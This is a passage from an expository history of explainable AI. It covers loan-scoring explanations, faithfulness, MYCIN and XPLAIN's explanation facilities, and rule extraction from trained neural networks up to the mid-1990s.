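# How explainability came to be treated as a central problem in artificial intelligence

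## What it means to explain an AI system

Explainability is the ability to give a person reasons for the outputs of an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Researchers in the field of explainable AI (XAI) build methods for producing these reasons and test whether they are accurate. Work on the problem began before the field had this name. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) recount in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* that the medical program MYCIN already had a sizeable explanation component in the 1970s, and that by the 1990s researchers were trying to understand trained neural networks. Since then, explainability has grown from a feature of a few programs into a subject of government funding, legislation and a very large literature.

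Whether explainability deserves to be treated as a central problem in AI depends partly on what counts as an explanation. Lenders, for example, use computers to score applicants, and the people they refuse want to know why.

### Five rules and a network

Suppose a bank uses five written rules to decide on small loans. Applicants earn points for each rule they meet, and the bank lends to anyone with six points or more. The applicant below earns four, so the bank turns her down.

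| Rule | Points if met | The applicant | Her points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of at least £25,000 a year | 2 | £28,000 | 2 |
| No missed payment in the past year | 3 | One missed payment | 0 |
| Debt repayments below 40% of income | 2 | 45% | 0 |
| Credit history of at least three years | 1 | Five years | 1 |
| Savings of at least £1,000 | 1 | £2,000 | 1 |

The applicant was refused because she lost three points for the missed payment and two for her debt repayments. She would have got the loan if she had avoided either problem. This is a local explanation, which accounts for one output. The full list of rules is a global explanation, which describes how the model behaves for everybody. It shows, for example, that somebody with a recent missed payment gets a loan only by meeting all four of the other rules. A model like this, whose form is simple enough for a person to understand directly,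 is called intrinsically interpretable.

Now the bank replaces the rules with a neural network. The network takes the same five facts as numbers and passes them through two layers of 100 units each. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a separate weight, adds the results and a constant of its own, and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. A last unit turns the second layer's outputs into an estimated chance that the applicant will repay. A training program sets the weights, rather than anyone at the bank. It starts from random values and adjusts them little by little until the estimates fit the records of past loans. The finished network has 10,801 weights and constants, called its parameters. It estimates a 0.71 chance that the same applicant will repay. The bank lends at 0.80 and above, so it refuses her again.

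The bank could keep nothing secret and give her all 10,801 numbers. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a strict test, under which a person understands a model only if they can take the inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. She could work through the five rules in seconds, but the network would require about 10,600 multiplications, which would take some thirty hours at ten seconds each. She would then have the figure 0.71 but still not know the reason for it.

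A single weight means very little on its own. In a toy network with two units, one computes savings minus debts and the other computes debts minus savings. Each outputs zero if its result is negative, and the score is the sum of the two outputs. Extra savings raise the score of an applicant who has more savings than debts, and lower the score of one who has more debts than savings. Neither unit's weights are enough to determine whether saving helps an applicant, because that depends on which unit is active, which depends on the applicant. The bank's network has 200 such units, and the second hundred work on mixtures produced by the first hundred.

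Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Explanations*, describe a conflict between making an explanation complete and making it understandable. A printout of every parameter and operation is complete, because anyone with a computer could use it to reproduce the system's behaviour, but it is too complex for a person to understand. The descriptions that people do understand often predict the behaviour poorly. To show the scale of the problem, they cite ResNet, an image-classification network with about 50 million parameters that performs some 10 billion operations to classify a single picture.

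Written rules are initially easier to explain than trained models. *Explaining AI systems, a problem renewed by the success of deep learning* (Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat, 2025) attributes this to how each is made. A programmer who writes "repayments below 40% of income" has an idea about borrowers in mind, and one can ask what it was, but a trained model has no such idea behind it. Written rules can still become hard to explain over time. The paper, written for the French data protection authority, cites a report on administrations that could no longer explain their own rule-based benefit calculations because decades of legal changes had accumulated in the code. Lipton also points out that a long enough list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

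Researchers have begun to test whether another AI system could read the numbers instead. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) gave a language model a network's weights as text, without letting it run the network. In a follow-up, *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), OpenAI's model Astra read about seventeen thousand numbers from small networks for simple video games. It reliably worked out where things were in the games, but it missed mechanics such as which action hits a mole in Whac-A-Mole, which an auditor would care about most. So even for a network not much larger than the bank's, being able to see the parameters is not yet enough to know the reason for a decision.

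A model can also be opaque because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "black box" for both this kind of model and one that is too complicated for any human to comprehend. If the bank kept its five rules secret, the applicant would know as little about them as she does about the network. Disclosing the rules would solve that problem, but the network would still be too complicated to understand even if the bank disclosed it.

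### Explanations made afterwards

The bank can still experiment on its network by changing one input, running the network again and seeing how the score changes. Most methods for explaining opaque models build on such experiments. They produce post-hoc explanations, which are accounts of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training.

Explanations of an AI system's decisions take several forms. A feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. If a bank's model scores a typical borrower at 0.82 and an applicant at 0.71, the method divides the shortfall of 0.11 among the inputs. It might assign −0.08 to a missed payment, −0.05 to repayments, −0.01 to income, +0.02 to credit history and +0.01 to savings. A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have reversed the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black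 Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the standard example, in which a lender tells an applicant with an income of £30,000 that £45,000 would have secured the loan. Both forms are local, meaning that they explain a single decision. For a global explanation, which covers the model as a whole, the bank can train a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the first. It might fit a list of five rules to the original model's decisions and present those rules as the explanation.

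Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. Martens and colleagues give a plain example of failure, a refusal that cites "employment stability" when the model never used it. A surrogate's failures are harder to see. If its rules agree with the network on 90% of applicants, then for 100 people in every 1,000 the bank is explaining a decision the network did not make. Rudin adds that even agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness, since two models can reach the same answers from different facts. A surrogate that used age might match the network's decisions well because length of credit history tends to rise with age, even though the network never used applicants' ages. If a surrogate matched the network completely, the bank would no longer need the network.

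Faithfulness is also harder to define than it first appears. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe a case in which a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score (the log-odds of default), but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries 2.5. An attribution method that Wells Fargo researchers proposed for refusal notices applies a consistent rule that splits the joint effect evenly, giving each factor 2. A notice with room for two reasons therefore names late payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either reason on the notice. The notice thus omits the facts most useful to the applicant, who would have no prompt to check her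 record of credit use if it contained an error.

Rudin's remedy is to use intrinsically interpretable models, whose explanations are faithful because they are the model. There is some evidence that this sacrifices little accuracy in lending. In *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) used about 10,000 real applications for credit secured on a home, each with 23 features, to build a model from ten small scorecards that a reader can inspect one by one. It predicted 73.8% of held-out cases correctly, compared with 73.1% for the best ordinary neural network they tried. However, this is one dataset of tidy columns with meaningful headings. Rudin grants that deep learning has brought major gains in tasks such as image recognition, where interpretability is also much harder to define.

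### Who is asking

An applicant, a developer and a regulator can want different things from an explanation of the same refusal. In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) argued that the question "is it interpretable?" is incomplete unless it specifies for whom.

Wachter and colleagues list three aims for the applicant: to understand the decision, to find grounds for contesting it, and to learn what to change before trying again. They argue that none of these requires an account of the network's internal logic. A counterfactual may be enough, but it can also mislead. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old whose bank advises her to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She saves for two years, assuming that being 34 will not matter and that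 $15,000 would do just as well. She is probably right if the bank uses a simple model, but with a complex one, both assumptions can be wrong even though the advice is formally correct. She cannot tell from the advice which kind of model the bank uses.

An applicant who is denied credit may also be asking something that no explanation of the model can answer. Martens and colleagues distinguish "Why did the system deny me credit?", which is about the model, from "Why am I not credit-worthy?", which is about the world.

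Developers want explanations that help them find faults in a model. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of learning where a model is more or less confident in order to improve it. In lending, a typical fault is a score that moves the wrong way. Chen and colleagues warn that a model without suitable constraints can rate a person with a longer credit history as a worse risk. An explanation that exposes this fault is valuable to the developer even if it is too technical to be of any use to the applicant.

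The regulator is interested in the whole pattern of decisions, because the bank could give every applicant an accurate reason and still treat one group unlawfully. Tomsett and colleagues add that an investigator may need to run old and invented cases through the system as it stood on the day of the decision, which is difficult if the bank keeps updating its model. Regulators also depend on faithfulness more than anyone, since a lender can hide its real reason behind an innocent-sounding one. US rules therefore require that the reasons in a refusal notice "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", as Shanklin and colleagues report. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts several explanations of an automated credit decision. The experts found them hard to understand and lacking in information, and the researchers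 could not say that any one method complied with European data protection law. The study was small, with nine questionnaires and six interviews.

The interests of applicants and lenders can conflict. A precise counterfactual shows the applicant how to qualify, but it also reveals the lender's threshold. Lipton observes that people already improve their credit ratings by requesting higher credit limits while spending the same, which does not improve their ability to repay. A lender therefore has a reason, apart from technical difficulty, to keep explanations vague.

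### Four working definitions

From here on, explainability means the ability to give a person reasons for a system's outputs, or the research field that pursues it. Interpretability is the extent to which a person can understand how a model works. Transparency is the openness of a model, or of the organisation that runs it, to inspection. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system, and a system is trustworthy if it deserves that trust. By these definitions, the bank's printed network is transparent but barely interpretable, and an applicant might trust it without good reason.

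Authors disagree about what "explainable" and "interpretable" mean. Arya and colleagues use the two words more or less interchangeably, while Gilpin and colleagues insist that they differ. In January 2026, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* still described interpretability as ill-defined.

### How to tell that a problem is central

Researchers often call explainability a central problem of AI. This claim is easy to make about almost any topic, but readers can check it against four signs.

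One measure of how central explainability has become is its share of AI publications. The share matters more than the count because AI research as a whole has grown enormously. In one database, Berkouk and colleagues found more than 15,000 papers on "Explainable AI" since 2016, but these could be a rising or a falling share of the total. Keyword searches also undercount older work because, as Rudin notes, many papers on interpretable models use neither "interpretable" nor "explainable" in the title.

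When a funder sets aside money specifically for explainability, that is stronger evidence of its interest than a statement would be, because it could have spent the money on something else. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, did this with a programme it announced in 2016. But the budget reflects the needs of a military agency, which may differ from those of the field.

Legal duties are a third sign. The European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the part that certain high-risk systems play in decisions that significantly affect them. Such a duty makes gaps in the research a problem for every organisation that has to comply. But legislators can require explanations that no one knows how to produce, so a legal duty is evidence that explainability is a priority and little evidence of progress in achieving it.

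Finally, researchers, laboratories and public bodies occasionally publish lists of open problems. A good list places explainability alongside other problems that compete for attention, which a collection of papers on explainability cannot do. But people tend to list problems they work on, so the inclusion of explainability is most significant when a list's authors are known for other work.

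## Explanation in expert systems, 1970 to 1990

MYCIN was one of the first programs that could explain its own actions. A group at Stanford University built it in the 1970s to advise physicians on which antibiotics to give for bacterial infections. It was an expert system, a program that reasons with rules drawn from human experts, in this case specialists in infectious disease. Written rules are easier to explain than a neural network, but over the next fifteen years or so researchers found that MYCIN's rules left much unexplained.

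### Reasoning backwards from a goal

Each MYCIN rule links conditions to a conclusion. Under one rule, if an organism is Gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence that it is *Neisseria*. The rule includes a number, 0.8, for how strongly the specialists believed the conclusion when the conditions are met, on a scale where 1 means certainty.

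MYCIN mostly applied such rules by backward chaining, which starts from a goal and works back to the facts needed to determine it, rather than starting from known facts and drawing whatever conclusions follow. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a chapter of the group's 1984 book about the project, gives a simple example. The goal is to determine C. One rule leads from B to C, so the program must first determine B. Another leads from A to B, so it must determine A. No rule leads to A, so it asks the physician whether A is true.

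For each goal, MYCIN checks whether it already has the answer. If it does not, it looks for rules that could supply one and turns each of their conditions into a new goal, which it handles the same way. When no rule can supply the answer, it asks the physician. Each question therefore comes from a rule that MYCIN is trying to apply to reach a goal, and MYCIN explains itself by showing the physician these rules and goals.

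### From a debugging command to WHY and HOW

The first version was a debugging tool. Edward Shortliffe, the medical student who wrote MYCIN for his dissertation, added a command called RULE that displayed the code for the rule behind the current question, written in the programming language LISP. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, another chapter of the 1984 book, the group then realised at its weekly meetings that the same rule in English would partly justify the question to a physician. They wrote a translator, which was practical because the rules used only about 60 basic functions, so the group could write an English template for each function instead of a description for each rule.

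When the MYCIN group published its first article in 1973, the program's only form of explanation was the translated rule. The group later wrote that it would be misleading to call explanation a primary focus of the original design, and that they could not recall when the idea first came up. But explanation quickly gained importance, and the group's October 1973 grant application listed it as one of three aims, alongside giving advice and letting experts teach the program new rules.

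A paper from the same year, *Computer-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making Project* (Gorry, 1972), influenced them greatly. Anthony Gorry of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had already built a diagnostic program that calculated probabilities, and he reported that it performed at the level of an expert on congenital heart disease. In his sample session, the user asks for the three most probable diseases and gets "2 with probability .68", followed by diseases 18 and 24. The user has to ask for the names of the diseases and never learns why disease 2 ranks first.

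In 1973 Gorry argued that if experts were to use and improve a program directly, it had to explain its reasons "in terms that the physician can understand", identifying each step and fact so that the experts could correct them. The Stanford group extended the argument to ordinary physicians, who would only want the program's advice and might refuse it if it came without reasons.

The RULE command did not meet Gorry's standard, since it showed only one rule, without its context. Randall Davis, who had joined the project, replaced it with WHY, which moves up the chain of goals, and added HOW, which moves down it. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) includes a consultation in which a physician uses both. MYCIN is trying to identify a bacterium, and its fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The physician types WHY.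 MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine the bacterium's category, and displays the rule it is trying to apply. The bacterium is already known to be Gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen, which satisfies three of the rule's conditions. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the bacterium belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria that normally live in the body. The physician types WHY again, and MYCIN moves up a level to show that another rule uses the category to work out the bacterium's identity.

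The physician then moves down the chain of reasoning instead, and asks HOW the program established that the bacterium can grow with or without oxygen. MYCIN cites rule 27, which supported that conclusion with a certainty factor of 0.8 and the alternative, that the bacterium cannot grow in oxygen, with 0.2. When the physician asks HOW it established the Gram stain, MYCIN prints "You said so" and the number of the question the physician had answered.

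MYCIN produced its explanations from a record called a history tree, which contained every goal, the rules the program tried for that goal, and the reason for each rule that failed. The explanations were faithful because they came from this record of what the program did. The simplest alternative was for programmers to write explanatory text in advance and attach it to each part of a program, but a programmer could then change the code and forget to update the text. However, the record covered only reasoning done with rules. MYCIN's method for choosing drugs was originally ordinary LISP code, and William Clancey, then a doctoral student, worked on turning it into rules so that the explanation routines could cover it.

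### What physicians asked for

By 1980 the group had been assuming for years that physicians would want explanations. Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, tested this with a survey of 146 physicians. Eighty-five had registered for a tutorial on medical computing at Stanford and filled in the questionnaire beforehand. The other 61 were those who replied (41%) from a random sample of 149 Stanford faculty members and affiliated local physicians. The questionnaire listed 15 things that a computer consultant should arguably do or be, and physicians marked each on a five-point scale, scored from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

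| A computer consultant should... | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| Be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| Display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| Make tests and therapies more cost-efficient | 0.85 |
| Learn automatically from medical experts | 0.84 |
| Display common sense | 0.75 |
| Simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
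| Not reduce the need for specialists | 0.46 |
| Take little effort to learn or use | 0.35 |
| Respond to voice commands | 0.26 |
| Not reduce the need for paraprofessionals | 0.26 |
| Greatly reduce what physicians must learn and remember | −0.08 |
| Never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 |
| Never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| Become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 |

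Explanation ranked first, as it did among 29 non-physicians who returned the form. Half of the tutorial's participants answered again afterwards. Their demands had risen from an average of 0.44 to 0.72, but the order of importance had not changed.

The physicians' ratings do not establish Teach and Shortliffe's conclusion that physicians would reject a system that gave dogmatic advice, even if its diagnoses were impressively accurate. Physicians rated each statement separately, so nobody had to choose between a system that explains itself and one that is right more often. The two statements about accuracy also demanded perfection. A physician could disagree that a computer should "never" be wrong because she does not expect that of her colleagues either, and still care a great deal about how often it is wrong. A statement that the system "should be at least as accurate as a specialist" might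 have been rated highest.

The survey is good evidence that these physicians wanted explanations, or at least thought they should want them. It cannot show whether they would have read the explanations on a busy ward or made better decisions because of them. Later researchers studied such behaviour in experiments on explanations and trust. The result also may not apply beyond Stanford, because more than half of the sample had signed up for a course on medical computing and the rest worked at or near one university hospital. Teach and Shortliffe acknowledge in a footnote that they cannot generalise with certainty to the whole profession, but they say in their recommendations that there is no reason to expect a national survey to differ markedly.

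### What the rules left out

Clancey had joined the project in January 1975, and he was soon puzzled by one of its simplest rules, which was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls that he knew what all the words meant but could not understand why the rule was correct.

MYCIN had a rule against giving tetracycline to young children, because the drug builds up in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, points out that MYCIN did not contain this reason. The rule linked the child's age directly to the advice, so a physician who typed WHY could see the rule but not the reason for it. The reason matters most when the rule should be broken. If an infection might kill the child, treating it is more important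 than avoiding stained teeth, but a physician who knows only the rule cannot see that.

Clancey discovered the extent of the problem when he built GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. Students need to learn how to approach a case, including what to consider first, and MYCIN could not explain that either. Often the program considered one hypothesis before another because somebody had typed in its rule first. In other places the order had a purpose that nobody had written down. For example, one rule checks that the patient is over 17 before it considers alcoholism, so that the program does not ask whether a small child drinks, but MYCIN processed these like any other two conditions. The missing reasons also made the program hard to maintain. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey (1982) reported that people who had not written the rules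 found them difficult to modify.

He responded by rebuilding the program as NEOMYCIN, which keeps medical facts separate from the strategy for using them. A strategic rule might have the program pursue the unusual causes of a disease if there are any, while a separate classification of diseases records which causes are unusual. A user can then ask WHY and HOW about the strategy as well as the medicine. The work took many hours with the physicians who had written the original rules, to work out the purposes of those rules.

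Writing down the missing reasons raises the problem of where to stop. Clancey observed that an explanation of the tetracycline rule soon gets into the theory of chemical bonds, and that most people are satisfied long before then. The right stopping point depends on what the listener already knows. *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* (Wallis and Shortliffe, 1982) describes a prototype that adjusted for this. Users rated their own expertise from 1 to 10, and the program left out steps that were too simple or too complex for them. A user at level 3 who asked how an overactive parathyroid gland causes kidney stones was told that it raises calcium in the blood, which causes the stones. If the user asked for more detail, the program added the breakdown of bone and the calcium in the urine.

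Clancey also found that experts were an unreliable source of reasons. When his group asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting conscious steps. A rule's justification is therefore different from a record of how an expert thinks. In his 1993 article, Clancey gave up his earlier view that a justification is an objective account of why a rule is correct. He now thought that people can give any number of rationales for or against a rule as circumstances change.

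### XPLAIN

William Swartout found the same gap in a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in high doses. His paper *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (1981) describes informal trials in which medical students and fellows used the program and asked him questions aloud. One asked why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. The program could list the steps it had taken but could not have given that explanation.

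The programmer needed to know the reasons for the program's steps in order to write it, but left them out because the program ran without them. Swartout compared running such a program to baking a cake from a recipe without knowing why it includes baking powder. He concluded that the way to keep the reasons was to have a computer write the program and record them as it worked.

His system, XPLAIN, has five parts:

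- The domain model holds facts about causes. For example, low potassium in the blood can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat, and so can too much digitalis.
- The domain principles hold general methods. One of them covers any finding that can cause the same danger as an overdose of the drug. If the patient has such a finding, the program should reduce the dose.
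- The writer is an automatic programmer. It starts from the goal of administering digitalis and uses the principles and the model to break this into smaller and smaller goals, until it reaches operations that the computer can carry out.
- The refinement structure is the record the writer leaves behind, a tree that connects each piece of the finished program to the goal it serves.
- The English generator uses this record to answer the physician's questions.

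When the writer reaches the goal of anticipating an overdose, it searches the model for findings that fit the principle. Low potassium and high calcium both fit, so it produces code that checks for each and lowers the dose if it is present. Because a patient can have both, the writer must also decide whether to reduce the dose once or twice, and the correct answer is twice.

The two programs answered differently when a physician typed "why" in response to a question. The old program, after asking for the patient's calcium level, replied that its top goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. XPLAIN, after asking for the potassium level, explained that low potassium makes the heart more likely to go into fibrillation, that digitalis has a similar effect, and that it would therefore reduce the dose if potassium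 was low. If the physician then asked why it needed the calcium level, XPLAIN gave a shorter answer that pointed out the similarity to the potassium case. It could also leave out record-keeping steps, which the old program had included in its explanations to physicians.

These explanations do more than trace the program's steps, and they are still faithful because the writer derived the code from the same facts that the explanations cite. But people first have to write down those facts and principles, and would have to do so again for a new field of medicine. Users may also not have benefited the most. Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, calls XPLAIN's explanations excellent but judges their content best suited to the engineers who build expert systems.

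### Five reasons to explain

By 1984 the Stanford group had five reasons for wanting an expert system to explain its reasoning. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* lists them as understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. Builders and users need to understand the system's knowledge to maintain it and use it well. Debugging was Shortliffe's original purpose, and it remained important because people build rule sets gradually. Users who learn something from a system are likely to come back to it. They are more likely to accept its conclusions on new cases if its reasoning on earlier ones seemed sensible. Physicians are morally and legally responsible for what they do on a system's advice, so they must understand the advice and sometimes need persuading that it is right.

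The chapter describes these reasons as overlapping, but persuasion and understanding can also conflict. Wallis and Shortliffe wanted explanations that could persuade users to accept unexpected advice, which helps the patient when the advice is correct. But if the advice is wrong, the physician's surprise may be the last chance to catch the error, and a persuasive explanation removes that chance. An explanation that helps her understand the reasoning would instead show her where to look for the mistake.

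An explanation can be convincing without being true. Clancey gives the example of medical students who learned to think of bacteria as eating glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists have since discredited this account of the low glucose, but it still works as a memory aid. A designer who judged explanations by how well users remembered or accepted them would have rated it highly.

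### Explanations that depart from the reasoning

MYCIN and XPLAIN both drew their explanations from how the program worked or how it was written. In 1989 Michael Wick and William Thompson proposed deliberately loosening this connection. They argued in *Reconstructive Explanation* that a trace of detailed steps suits the engineers who maintain a system far better than it suits the people who use it. An effective explanation often has to reorganise the reasoning substantially and add other information to support the result. They therefore treated explanation as a separate problem, with its own problem-solving process.

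That process takes some elements of what the expert system did and looks for a plausible path between them. Wick distinguishes the resulting "line of explanation" from the system's own "line of reasoning". If the system's method is too complicated for a particular user, the explanation can substitute a simpler method that the system never used. For tetracycline, a reconstructed explanation given to the physician could include discoloured teeth, although the program had considered only the child's age. XPLAIN could have given the same explanation only if its writer had used the fact about teeth to produce the rule.

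Wick defends the approach by comparing it with how human experts explain their work. Experts cannot remember many details of how they solved a problem, so they combine what they remember with other knowledge, such as textbook material. He suggests that this freedom to draw on other knowledge may be part of why human explanations are so good. He also suggests that reconstruction could help check a system's work, because trying to justify a rule the system had learned from experience might reveal exceptions to it. The wider idea that explaining is a task in its own right caused heated discussion at workshops in 1988 and 1990, but by 1993 most participants at a similar workshop supported it.

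With a reconstructed explanation, the user can no longer check the system's actual reasoning. Gorry had wanted every step identified so that an expert could correct the wrong ones, but a reconstruction may omit the wrong step. If a faulty rule led the system to recommend a drug that also had a good textbook argument in its favour, the physician would read the textbook argument and the faulty rule would remain in use for later patients.

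## Explaining neural networks and other learned models, 1990 to 2011

People had written MYCIN's rules, so to explain its advice the program only had to record which rules it used and translate them into English. A neural network trained on past cases has no written rules to translate. From about 1990, researchers trying to explain such a network had to work out rules from its weights or behaviour, then check that the rules matched what the network did.

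Early work on explanation faded along with expert systems after the mid-1980s, according to *A historical perspective of explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Confalonieri, Coba and colleagues, 2021). Separate groups in machine learning, recommender systems and other areas then took up the problem of explanation, mostly at different times.

### Named units and hidden units

In 1988 Stephen Gallant described an early neural network for medical diagnosis that was still close to an expert system, with nearly every unit standing for a named symptom, disease or treatment. According to Baron (1994), in *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks*, the program justified a conclusion by listing the inputs that supported it, from the largest weight to the smallest, until the listed weights added up to more than all the others. The remaining inputs could not then reverse the conclusion. If a disease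 unit has four symptoms as inputs, with weights of 5, 4, 2 and 1, the first symptom is not enough (5 against 7), but the first two are (9 against 3), so the program produces the rule that a patient with those two symptoms has the disease. Doctors judged such rules reasonable, though the method produced many of them and not all were relevant.

Most networks also have hidden units between the inputs and the output, and training determines their roles. Researchers could sometimes work out what these units did. Baron describes a network that David Rumelhart and colleagues trained in 1986 on the relationships within two families of twelve people, one English and one Italian. One hidden unit distinguished the nationalities, another the generations and another the branches of the family. But each such finding required close study of one network and did not give researchers a method they could use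 on other networks.

Hidden units are usually hard to interpret. Craven (1996) explains in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* that a network often encodes a meaningful feature as a pattern across many hidden units, and that each unit helps encode several features. A bank's network might have learned something equivalent to "unreliable payer" without any single unit representing it.

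### Extracting rules unit by unit

Craven defines rule extraction as the task of producing a description of a trained network that people can understand and that closely approximates the network's predictions. His simplest example has one output unit and five inputs, each true or false, with weights of 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4. The unit outputs "yes" if the weights of the true inputs add up to more than 9. Three rules describe it completely. The output is "yes" if:

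- inputs 1, 2 and 3 are true;
- inputs 1 and 2 are true and input 5 is false; or
- inputs 1 and 3 are true and input 5 is false.

Under the second rule, for example, inputs 1 and 2 contribute 10, and the only input that could lower the total is false.

Searching for such rules quickly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. A rule can require an input to be true, require it to be false, or ignore it, so a network with 30 inputs has 3³⁰ possible rules, about 206 trillion. For a single unit, the sign of each weight shows whether "true" or "false" pushes towards a "yes", which reduces the number to 2³⁰, about a billion.

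Several groups therefore extracted rules one unit at a time, describing each hidden unit in terms of the inputs and the output in terms of the hidden units, and then joined the two sets. This works only if the hidden units behave like statements that are either true or false. *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* (1991) reported that they did in networks that researchers had originally built from written rules. Those units also kept the names of the terms in the rules. Hidden units in ordinary networks often take values in between, and Craven warns that the extracted rules can then describe them badly. The rule sets also tend to grow with the network, even if a larger network has learned nothing more complicated.

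### Testing the network as a whole

In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (1995), Thrun tested rules against the whole network. His method, validity interval analysis, proves a rule by showing that it can have no exceptions. Suppose the rule is that a robot arm is safe whenever its joint angles fall within certain ranges. The method starts from the assumption that the angles are within those ranges but the network classifies the position as unsafe. It gives every unit an interval of possible values, then narrows these intervals by working forwards from the inputs and backwards from the output. It does this with linear programming, which finds the largest and smallest values a sum can take under given limits. If the angles only allow outputs between 0.6 and 0.9, but "unsafe" requires an output below 0.5, the assumption is impossible and the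 rule is correct for every position it covers.

Thrun tried his method on a network trained on 8,192 examples to predict the movements of a five-jointed arm, which would hit the table it stood on in some positions. To find rules, he started from a single arm position and widened the ranges as long as the proof succeeded. One rule set only upper limits on two joint angles and covered 17.1% of all positions. Most rules were far narrower. On average, the first 10 rules together covered 30.2% of positions, the first 100 covered 47.8%, and the first 10,000 covered only 84.4%, because rules close to the boundary between safe and unsafe positions could cover only tiny regions.

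Each of these rules was provably true of the network, but 10,000 of them were too many for anyone to understand. Thrun wrote that "Neural networks are their own best description", and doubted that compact and accurate rules exist for every network.

In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996), Craven and Shavlik gave up proof that their description matched the network in order to keep it short. Their program, TREPAN, builds a decision tree, which classifies a case through a series of questions, each depending on the answer to the one before. TREPAN first has the network classify its training examples, then looks for the question that best separates those examples according to the network's answers. A question can take the form "Are at least two of these three conditions true?", which an ordinary tree would need several questions to express.

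Programs that build decision trees directly from data have fewer examples left after each question, so they often choose the later questions badly. TREPAN avoids this by generating random cases that fit the answers so far and having the network classify them. In the experiments, it used at least 1,000 cases to choose each question.

TREPAN then extends the branch where it could gain the most agreement with the network. It scores each branch by multiplying the share of cases that reach it by the share of those cases on which the tree and the network disagree. A branch with 30% of cases and 20% disagreement scores 0.06, so TREPAN extends it before a branch with 10% of cases and 40% disagreement, which scores 0.04. TREPAN stops when every branch almost certainly contains only one class, or when the tree reaches a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 questions.

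They compared TREPAN's trees with those that C4.5, a widely used program, learned directly from the data.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN's agreement with network | Questions in C4.5 tree | Questions in TREPAN tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters (DNA sequences that start the reading of a gene) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
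| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Votes in the US Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four tasks, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. They had fewer but longer questions. On promoters, they contained an average of 23.8 conditions, compared with 11.2 for C4.5's. Craven and Shavlik used size to measure how easy the trees were to understand, and did not test the trees on readers.

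The promoter trees agreed with the network on 85.7% of examples but were correct on 87.6%. Because there are only two possible answers, the accuracy and agreement rates imply that the network was right and the tree wrong on about 9% of examples, while the tree was right and the network wrong on about 6%. On that 6%, the tree classified the DNA correctly but did not accurately explain how the network classified it.

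### The 1995 taxonomy

When a neural network makes a mistake, a rule extracted from it can either copy the mistake or classify the case correctly. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, called this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. Zhou argued that researchers had confused two goals, and that they should ignore fidelity if they want an accurate model that people can read, and ignore accuracy if they want to understand a particular network. A bank that must explain its network's refusals needs fidelity, even if rules that departed from the network would have made better decisions.

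Zhou was criticising a framework from the field's standard survey, by Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*. It judges extracted rules by four criteria:

- Accuracy is the share of new cases that the rules classify correctly.
- Fidelity is the share of new cases on which the rules agree with the network.
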